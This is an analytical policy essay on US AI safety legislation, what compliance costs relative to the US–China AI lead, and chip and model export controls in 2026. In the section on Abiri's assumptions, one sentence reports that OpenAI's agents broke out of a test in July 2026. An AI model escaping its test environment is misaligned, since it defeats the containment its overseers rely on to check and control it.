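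In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. These totals overstate Leading the Future's influence, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats and had little record on AI. In its largest bet of the general election, two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and came out in favour of state AI regulation.

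NBC's exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Those voters may still accept the argument about China, since a person can dislike AI and want America to lead in it. But a candidate who uses that argument now has to persuade people who want protection from AI as well as from China. Leicht warned earlier in 2026 that accelerationists were only postponing regulation, and that by opposing every proposal they were leaving others to write the eventual rules.

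The main federal bill has moved in the direction he feared. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing such an override. In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covered only developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and barred states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. After the election Trahan instead proposed a federal minimum that states could exceed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her revision would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI, and that she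 may go ahead without Obernolte.

From January 2027 Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. They would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House to override a veto by Trump. The states will probably keep making most of the rules until some Republicans want a federal law.

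### What the rules cost

The best-known estimate of what safety rules cost comes from Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He summarises what SB 53, the RAISE Act and a leading federal proposal would require of the biggest developers:

- publish the document that says what their models should and shouldn't do
- write a safety policy and publish it
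- leave whistleblowers alone
- test whether a model could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons
- tell the government if it could, or if something goes badly wrong during testing

Nothing on the list requires a licence, a waiting period or a limit on computing power.

Alexander bases his estimate of the cost of safety testing on two non-profits that already test models, METR and Apollo Research, whose budgets he guesses at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to do the same work. He thought training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1 per cent. He adds another 1 per cent for the rules that safety advocates are likely to want next. If America can train a model ten times as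 large as China's best, a 2 per cent increase in cost reduces that to about 9.8 times.

The Institute for Progress's figures make it possible to turn this into time. They imply that each doubling of America's compute advantage is worth 3.25 to 4.5 months of lead, before Chinese companies copy anything. If budgets stay the same, the loss is

months of lead lost = months per doubling × log₂(1 + added cost)

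| Added cost of training | A tenfold advantage becomes | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 4 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 3 weeks |
| 50% | 6.7 times | 2 to 2.5 months |
| 100% | 5 times | 3 to 4.5 months |

Alexander's estimate of the delay is rough, since it comes from guessed budgets and conversations. But even if it is too low by a factor of five, the rules would take only a few weeks off America's seven-month lead.

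Delay could matter more than money if safety tests hold up research as well as releases. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months, and a law makes it test each one for a month before release. If its researchers can start on the next model during the test, every model reaches the public a month late, but the delay never grows. If they have to wait until the test ends, each model takes five months instead of four. The company then loses about 2.4 months of progress every year, and a seven-month lead over a rival that didn't slow down would be gone in about three years. None of the rules on Alexander's list makes developers stop work in this way, though Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models comes closer.

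Alexander is much more worried about laws like Colorado's original AI Act. It would have made schools, hospitals and small businesses assess their AI every year for "algorithmic discrimination" and let people appeal against decisions the AI had helped to make. Such rules cost AI companies little but might put their customers off using AI at all. Because China hopes to win by using AI in factories and public services, he thinks adoption is the worst place for America to slow down.

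If he is right, the original FRONTIER Act would have overridden the wrong laws. It would have stopped states from adding safety duties for the largest developers, but left them free to regulate the businesses that use AI. People who want American AI to win the world market should object to that more than people racing to superintelligence, because adoption matters much more to the first group.

Alexander even thinks that safety rules might help America stay ahead. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and better protection would keep out Chinese spies. He also argues that a small rule now could prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher ones. Both arguments are plausible, but a company can report its security practices without improving them, and nobody can yet point to a theft or accident that SB 53 prevented.

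### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri argues that deregulating to beat China makes sense only if three things are true: a temporary speedup produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first makes a country safer even if it skipped safety precautions to get there. Someone who wants to deregulate so that AI produces cures sooner needs only the second to be true.

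Abiri argues that an American lead wouldn't last. He points out that America's advantage on a common test of general knowledge shrank from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later, although America had far more computing power. The gap shrank partly because it has to close once both countries' models get nearly everything right. On Epoch's broader measure, America has kept a short lead. Abiri accepts that giving up safety rules might be rational if even a year's lead brought decisive benefits. Aschenbrenner thinks it would, so the objection that a lead wouldn't last won't persuade him.

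Abiri's evidence that rules needn't slow anyone down comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets new firms try out products under supervision, which cut their approval time by 40 per cent. The median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months before a reform in 1992 to 9.9 months in recent years. He admits that some rules do harm, such as the Dodd-Frank Act on banking, which added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs and burdened small banks the most.

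These cases show that good administration can greatly reduce the delay a rule causes, but they don't show that the delay would be short enough for AI. The improved drug review still takes longer than America's lead over China. If Congress required that kind of approval before a company could begin its next model, the deregulators would be right about the delay. The British scheme is an easier way through existing rules, so it offers little evidence on whether new ones would slow firms down.

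Abiri argues that dangerous abilities spread quickly, so a country that races without safeguards will soon face others using the same abilities, first for disinformation and hacking, then for biological weapons, and will eventually face systems that nobody controls. A deregulator can reply that this spread also limits what American rules achieve, because a Chinese open-weight model will offer the same abilities within months, with or without safeguards. That is a fair point about misuse, although a few months is enough time to fix a lot of software, but it doesn't apply to accidents. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026, stricter American rules could have helped regardless of what China did.

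### The deregulators' best replies

The complaint about fifty different sets of rules has some force. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its head, Matt Schruers, says some online safety laws make companies check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). When state laws impose the same duty in different versions, a company can comply by obeying the strictest, but that doesn't work when two laws contradict each other.

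The frontier safety laws are a weaker example. California's and New York's laws require much the same documents from large developers, as Utah's failed bill would have. The trade group also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption, and the group assumed the adoption figures. Even if those figures are right, they mostly concern laws that discourage people from using AI.

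A federal standard that overrode state laws would solve the problem of contradictory laws if it contained some rules. Trahan's minimum standard would solve less of the problem, because each state could still add its own rules. Fiefia objects to even a temporary freeze on state laws, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI."

Other critics worry more about future rules than current ones. One of Astral Codex Ten's readers thought that outside audits and chips that report their location would cost far more than Alexander's extra 1 per cent, because companies would have to redesign how they sell chips and run data centres. Another pointed out that many safety advocates also want to stop training runs from growing, which would hold companies back more each year as they bought more chips. Such a limit on compute could shorten the US lead by months instead of days.

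But rules can loosen as well as tighten. California passed a milder law after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Colorado weakened its AI Act. Legislators would also have to vote for each stricter rule, and opponents could fight it then.

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is strongest where compliance costs are fixed. Safety testing that costs $25 million adds 0.1 per cent to the cost of a $25 billion training run but 25 per cent to that of a $100 million run. Legislators have tried to avoid this by exempting smaller developers. Utah's bill, for instance, applied only above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and placed its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. As chips get cheaper, more developers will cross a fixed computing threshold unless someone keeps raising it. OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive also gave money to opposite sides of the Bores race,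 so they can't both have been seeking the same regulatory protection.

Some readers cited Europe as a warning, since it regulates technology heavily and has few leading AI companies. Abiri draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration rules and rigid labour markets much more than digital regulation. Most of those problems are older than Europe's AI law, so Europe's example doesn't isolate the law's effect.

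### China has rules too

Sacks defended the repeal of Biden's order by saying that it had hamstrung American companies with no thought for whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not". But China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023. Companies must register their algorithms, pass security assessments before offering a service to the public and keep its output in line with "core socialist values". Regulators held back Ernie Bot, a chatbot made by the search company Baidu, for about six months.

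Abiri uses Ernie Bot to show that China does regulate AI, but the case also shows that a badly run approval process can delay a product by almost as long as America's lead. Regulators later standardised the paperwork and approved most leading Chinese models within weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Chinese officials had also softened the rules before they took effect by dropping a plan to license every service in advance.

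Unlike SB 53, Chinese regulation mainly controls what chatbots tell the public, and a company can win approval without showing that it could stop a model from escaping. The rules apply to services offered to the public, so they do less to slow research. A Chinese developer therefore needs more approval before release than an American one, but may face less scrutiny of catastrophic risks. The United States could add a good deal of safety testing before its companies took longer than Chinese ones to release their products.

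### What would settle it

SB 53 has been in force for nearly a year, so people no longer have to rely on analogies to bank and drug regulation. The most useful figure would be the number of days between the end of each new model's training and its release, with the reason for each delay. SB 53 required neither Anthropic's six-week delay in November nor the government's intervention in June, and anyone who counted only the days would wrongly blame the law for both.

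Companies could also report how many people and how much computing power they use to comply with each law. They have a motive to exaggerate, so an outside auditor should check the figures, but their behaviour would be harder to fake. If compliance is expensive, some developers would be likely to train models with just under 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, or to release new ones in Texas before California. For laws like Connecticut's, researchers could check whether businesses there adopt AI more slowly than similar businesses in neighbouring states.

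America's lead over China may have grown during SB 53's first year. That doesn't prove the law was harmless, because the growth could have other causes. But if the law were causing America to lose its lead, there should be some evidence by now, and advocates of deregulation haven't identified a frontier model that SB 53 delayed.

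## Should the United States withhold chips and models from China, or sell them?

Accelerationists who agree about domestic AI laws often disagree about selling chips to China. Those racing to build superintelligence want to withhold chips, because every chip could help a Chinese laboratory catch up. Those who want the world to run on American technology want to sell them, because customers who can't buy American chips may buy from Huawei instead. People who value speed in itself have little reason to withhold anything, since they also count faster work at a Chinese laboratory as progress.

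The Trump administration includes people from the first two groups. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as favouring chip sales to China, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, as more hawkish. In November 2026, BIS, the bureau in Lutnick's department that runs export controls, issued a strict rule on rented chips and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release (BIS, 2026).

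### What there is to sell

The debate is usually about chips, but the United States and its allies have several other things to sell, some of which are easier to take back than others.

| What they could sell | What a Chinese buyer gets | Could they take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | The means to make its own chips for years | No, though they could stop servicing the machines |
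| Chips | A fixed amount of compute | No |
| Rented compute in other countries | The same compute while the contract lasts | Yes |
| Use of a closed model | Answers, which the buyer can also train on | They could end access, but the buyer keeps the answers |

The two camps have the least reason to disagree about chipmaking equipment, because a company that wants China to depend on its chips shouldn't want China to be able to make its own. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told senators in June 2026 that controls on this equipment were crucial to the American lead, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

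Renting chips to Chinese companies should appeal to people who want American market share, because the customers pay for American technology and can lose access at any time. People who want the United States to reach superintelligence first would object that a Chinese company keeps any model it trained on those chips after the lease ends.

### Four years of chip controls

The Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which argues against the controls, lists the main rules up to mid-2025. The table continues the history to November 2026.

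| Date | Decision | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls | Licences for advanced chips and the machines that make them, including some foreign products |
| October 2023 | Revision | New performance thresholds that cover more chips; limits on sales to other countries on behalf of Chinese companies |
| December 2024 | Revision | Many more Chinese companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist; more kinds of chipmaking machine |
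| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Licences for advanced chips across most of the world; the Trump administration dropped it in May |
| April 2025 | Halt to H20 sales | Nvidia could no longer ship the chip it had designed to satisfy the earlier rules; sales resumed that summer |
| January 2026 | H200 rule | Case-by-case approval for a much better chip |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Licences for chips that Chinese companies would rent abroad; formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule |

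The H20 shows how hard it is to base export controls on chip performance. Nvidia weakened the chip for the Chinese market, but it was still good at *inference*, which means running a trained model. According to the Cairo Review, supporters of controls came to see inference as the last hardware chokepoint because AI agents need so much of it.

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is more powerful than the H20 but not Nvidia's best chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the terms of the rule that followed. Nvidia may send China at most half as many chips as it ships to customers in the United States, and the sales must not reduce American supply. Buyers must screen their own customers. On their way to China, the chips pass through the United States, where an independent laboratory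 must test them and the government collects a 25 per cent tariff on arrival.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to approve these sales faster. By May 2026 BIS had licensed 272,000 chips for four companies, according to House committee documents described in Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Of these, 150,000 were for Tencent, which was already on a Pentagon list of firms linked to China's military. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts the total for all Chinese buyers at nearly 880,000. Alibaba alone had asked for about 950,000 and got 75,000.

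Few of these chips reached China. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Chinese government was holding them up. In August it let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, but made the companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Financial Express reports that by November several large companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter.

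Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related chips to China for the quarter that ended in October. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, too few to account for most of the stock in Hong Kong. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

### Renting abroad

Chinese companies could still rent the chips they couldn't import. The October 2023 rule stopped exporters from sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China. As The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the rule left unclear whether this covered chips that a Malaysian data centre bought itself and rented to a Chinese company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the world's biggest importers of AI chips.

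On 16 November 2026, BIS posted a rule that requires exporters to get a licence before sending chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Even at 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, the amount of training computation at which several American bills start to classify a model as frontier. A Chinese developer could therefore run small experiments on that many chips but could not train a leading model.

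Linked data centres count as one under the limit, so a company renting out chips can't avoid it by splitting a training run between buildings. Companies can still rent any number of chips for systems that only recommend products or videos. The rule separately requires licences for shipments to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, but not if the recipient is American and the supplier reports the shipment.

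WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, doubts that BIS has the authority for all of these restrictions. BIS used to tell companies that renting out computing power wasn't an export, and it asked Congress for a new law to control it, but the bill hasn't passed. According to The National Law Review, BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule always covered such rentals, which would make many past contracts illegal. A data centre might win a court challenge to this interpretation, which would reopen the largest gap in the controls.

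### A scandal and four bills

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argues that the United States should sell chips to China. In May 2025 he called export controls a failure, saying they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster. He also argues that the United States benefits when developers around the world build on American technology. Supporters of the controls reply that selling advanced chips would strengthen China's military and help its AI companies catch up with American ones.

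Lawmakers are pressing for at least four bills, which The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) and The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describe:

- The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip sales to countries such as China, much as it can block arms sales.
- The Chip Security Act would make companies track where advanced chips are.
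- The Match Act would press allies to stop servicing China's chipmaking machines.
- The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear power over rented compute.

Republicans hope to attach some of these to the annual defence bill, which Trump would find hard to veto. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple would pass as high as 65 per cent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). He wants tighter rules, so his estimate may be optimistic. A similar effort failed in 2025, when a measure to give American buyers priority was dropped from the final defence bill.

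These laws would make it harder for Trump to trade chips for concessions such as soybean purchases. They could also stop a later president from trading chips for inspections of Chinese data centres. People who want to withhold chips now and bargain with them later, as Aschenbrenner does, need the law to leave someone the power to do so.

Trump hasn't settled on a policy. On 20 November he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none, but warned that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he also suggested China might buy Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, once better ones exist. Selling only older chips would limit the quality of each chip but not the number sold. A country with plenty of electricity can use several older chips in place of one new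 one, so a limit on the number matters more than a limit on age.

### Withholding models

The Diffusion Rule would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Since the administration dropped it, American companies have mostly decided for themselves whom to serve, and Chinese developers have used false accounts and foreign resellers to get around the companies' restrictions.

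The US government went much further for a couple of weeks in June 2026, when it demanded that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals and the company responded by taking two models offline for everyone. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States, which is probably why the demand was based on nationality instead of location. People who want American AI to win the world market should dislike this method, because it would have cut off legitimate foreign customers, such as a German hospital, along with Chinese hackers.

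The US government is preparing more selective measures. Anthropic notes that the White House has issued a memo on distillation and that a House committee unanimously passed a bill against it. Anthropic also says Chinese laboratories use American models to write code and run experiments. If that is common, access to a good model partly makes up for a shortage of researchers, and the benefit will grow as models automate more of the research.

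The market-share argument is weaker for models than for chips because customers can replace a model more easily. Selling chips to China might create dependent customers, but selling access to a model could help China train a replacement. The choice between selling and withholding hardly applies to open-weight models, since a developer can't publish a model to the world and withhold it from one country.

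### Signs that the controls work

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said the impact of supplying restricted American chips would be "huge, really huge". The executive also dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's efforts to make its own. A buyer might exaggerate to get the rules relaxed, but Alibaba's application for 950,000 chips is stronger evidence of a shortage. At $30,000 each, they would cost $28.5 billion, more than half of what Alibaba had promised to spend on AI and cloud computing over three years. Alibaba may have asked for more than it needed because it expected a cut, but it wouldn't have asked for nearly that many if it were satisfied with Huawei's chips.

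Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei's output will fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that time. If Nvidia went from 100 units to 250 while Huawei went from 4 to 5, Huawei's output would rise by a quarter but halve relative to Nvidia's. The projection is based on the companies' plans, and Anthropic wants strict controls, so the figures need checking against what Huawei actually makes. But even if the true figures are three times as high, Huawei couldn't come close to replacing Nvidia.

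China's factories face two main obstacles, and money alone can't quickly remove either. The first is lithography, the process of printing circuits on silicon with light. Shorter wavelengths print finer circuits, and the best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it can't sell them to China. Chinese factories use older machines that work at 193 nanometres and print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips. If each pass spoiled 5 per cent of the chips, four passes would leave about 81 per cent usable. The older machines also need foreign parts and servicing, which is why the Match Act targets maintenance.

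The second obstacle is memory. An AI processor sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data as fast as the processor can use it. According to Anthropic, China can't yet make this memory at scale. A factory that could make a million processors but had memory for only 300,000 could finish only 300,000 AI chips, however much it improved the processors.

Investors also think the controls matter. On 17 November, the day after BIS posted the rule on renting, shares in the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by as much as 6.5 and 6.8 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Shares in SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9 per cent. One day's trading is only a guess about the future, but investors apparently expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI developers now, as the hawks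 argue, and to help Chinese chipmakers later, as Huang argues.

### Signs that they leak

Smuggling is common enough that Huang no longer denies it. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Anthropic notes that federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

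Renting was a much larger gap. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggling, according to The Business Times. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in South-East Asia on American chips they couldn't legally import.

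Phenomenal World argues that DeepSeek's R1 shows the controls had failed. Either DeepSeek built it without the best American chips, in which case the chips weren't essential, or it obtained them illegally, in which case the controls didn't work. But controls can slow a country down without stopping it. If DeepSeek paid double for smuggled chips, or spent a year learning to manage with fewer, the controls still hindered it. They should be judged by how much better DeepSeek's models would have been with all the chips it wanted.

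Aqib Zakaria's October estimates put American compute at about 30 million H100 equivalents and Chinese compute at about 2 million, nearly half of it rented abroad. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100. By the Institute for Progress's figures, each doubling of the American compute advantage adds 3.25 to 4.5 months to the American lead, not counting any gains Chinese companies make by copying.

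| Change | China's compute | American advantage | Effect on the lead before copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 million | 15 times | None |
| All 880,000 licensed chips arrive | 2.9 million | 10 times | Shrinks by about 2 months |
| Alibaba also gets all it asked for | 3.8 million | 8 times | Shrinks by 3 to 4 months |
| China loses its rented chips | 1 million | 30 times | Grows by 3.3 to 4.5 months |

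If China's two million chips already include some of the licensed ones, the second and third rows overstate the loss. If copying always closes half of the gap, all the effects are half as large. But the third row is awkward for anyone who opposes safety rules because of China and still wants to sell it chips, since granting all these requests would shorten the lead by almost as much as halving American compute.

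### Who is keeping American chips out of China?

Huang has argued that selling chips to China makes its developers depend on America, while a ban gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow. This was a reasonable prediction, but in 2026 much of Huawei's protection came from Beijing. Washington licensed the sale of nearly 880,000 chips, and the Chinese government kept most of them out. It could do the same to any chip that threatened Huawei, so American permission to sell matters less than Huang suggested.

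Beijing's restrictions also don't show that the chips are useless to China. Beijing made companies keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, which let Chinese developers use American chips while Chinese data centres kept buying from Huawei. By both sides' reasoning, this serves China well, since its developers get the compute that the hawks want to deny them and Huawei keeps the protected market that Huang warned about. The November rule makes the arrangement harder to sustain, because Chinese companies will need to find somewhere to run those chips.

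Amodei wrote in January that "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips." He thinks China will build its own chip industry whatever America does, and that selling it chips in the meantime only gives it "a big boost". The events of 2026 support his claim about addiction better than Huang's. Alibaba clearly wanted to buy, so those events don't rule out dependence, but Alibaba couldn't make that decision itself.

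The controls have cost American companies some money. Huang has estimated China's AI market at $50 billion. The Cairo Review claims that the controls have cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars and damaged its research budgets. Nvidia's results show little sign of this. Business Today reports that the $2.4 billion from China was about 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter, which implies a total of about $109 billion. A company earning that much in three months can pay for research without sales to China. Smaller suppliers, especially makers of chipmaking machines, may have a stronger case.

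### Do controls provoke the race?

The Cairo Review's more serious objection is that controls create the race they are meant to win. It traces the idea of restricting compute to people concerned with AI safety. It argues that they may have been right to worry about terrorists using AI, but that applying the idea to China was a mistake. Huawei is now trying to rebuild China's whole chip supply chain, and American officials believe that whichever country reaches AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the Cairo Review's view, officials in Beijing know of this belief but probably haven't thought through what it implies. Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

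The usual reply is that China was trying to make its own chips well before the controls of October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. This shows that Beijing wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls could still have affected its efforts. Before 2022 the state could pay for factories, but it had trouble persuading Alibaba to buy worse chips than Nvidia's. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who had no alternative. They also slowed those chipmakers down by denying them the best chipmaking machines. Projections for Huawei suggest that the slowdown has mattered more so far, but a dependable home market may become more valuable over a decade.

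Withholding chips from China increases demand for Chinese chips, while withholding chipmaking machines makes those chips harder to produce. A government that withheld only chips would be helping Huawei, so the provocation argument is stronger against chip controls alone than against both controls together.

There is less evidence that the controls have pushed Beijing into a race for AGI. Four years after the controls began, the government hadn't visibly pooled Chinese companies' chips for one enormous project. It may still do so if the shortage gets worse, because a government with few chips has more reason to decide who gets them. The rule on renting could encourage such pooling, since it takes compute from private companies without reducing the state's supply.

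The most frightening version of the objection concerns Taiwan, where American companies' best chips come from. The Cairo Review warns that Beijing might act against the island if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Controls could also increase the temptation, because losing Taiwan's chips in a war would hurt China less if it already couldn't buy them, while still depriving its rival. This doesn't make an invasion likely, since Beijing would have much else to lose. But even a small increase in the risk could matter more than a few months of lead, and American advocates of withholding chips rarely take it into account.

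China can also retaliate with minerals. According to The Business Times, the two governments had a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology controls while China kept supplying minerals that American industry needs. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, The Straits Times reported in *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The next day Xi received Trump warmly in Shenzhen. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Beijing badly wanted to stop "this spiral of additional export controls" and needed to keep Trump friendly to do it.

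That meeting is some evidence against The Cairo Review's claim that controls rule out cooperation on safety. Days after the strictest chip rule so far, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI. The two governments announced no details, so the agreement may have no effect. But it suggests that Beijing will discuss safety even while it is angry about chip controls, perhaps because it hopes to regain access to some chips.

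### Evidence to look for in 2027

The rule on renting chips should produce the best evidence so far on whether a lack of compute holds China back, provided BIS enforces it and the courts don't strike it down. If compute is the constraint, developers that trained their models in South-East Asia should fall behind Chinese rivals that have enough chips at home. A crackdown on distillation would affect both groups, so comparing them would help separate the effect of chips from that of copying. If rented chips made up a third of China's compute, losing them should add about 2 to 2.5 months to the American lead, or half as much if copying accounts for half of the difference.

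If nothing changes, researchers will need to know whether the chips did not matter or Chinese companies kept renting them through intermediaries. Malaysia's trade minister says data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Researchers could use those records to check whether Chinese customers left.

Huawei's output in 2027 will test the claim that controls create a strong competitor. If it reaches 2 per cent of Nvidia's, as projected, the controls will still be slowing China's chipmakers more than helping them. If it reached 10 per cent, with Chinese memory in the chips, Huang's warning would be much more plausible. Beijing's own import limits would be partly responsible, however, and the best way to separate their effect from that of the American controls would be for Beijing to let in the 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong. If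 Chinese companies then cancelled orders from Huawei, that would show that American sales can hold back a Chinese rival. If they bought both and kept asking for more, Nvidia's chips would only be adding to China's supply.
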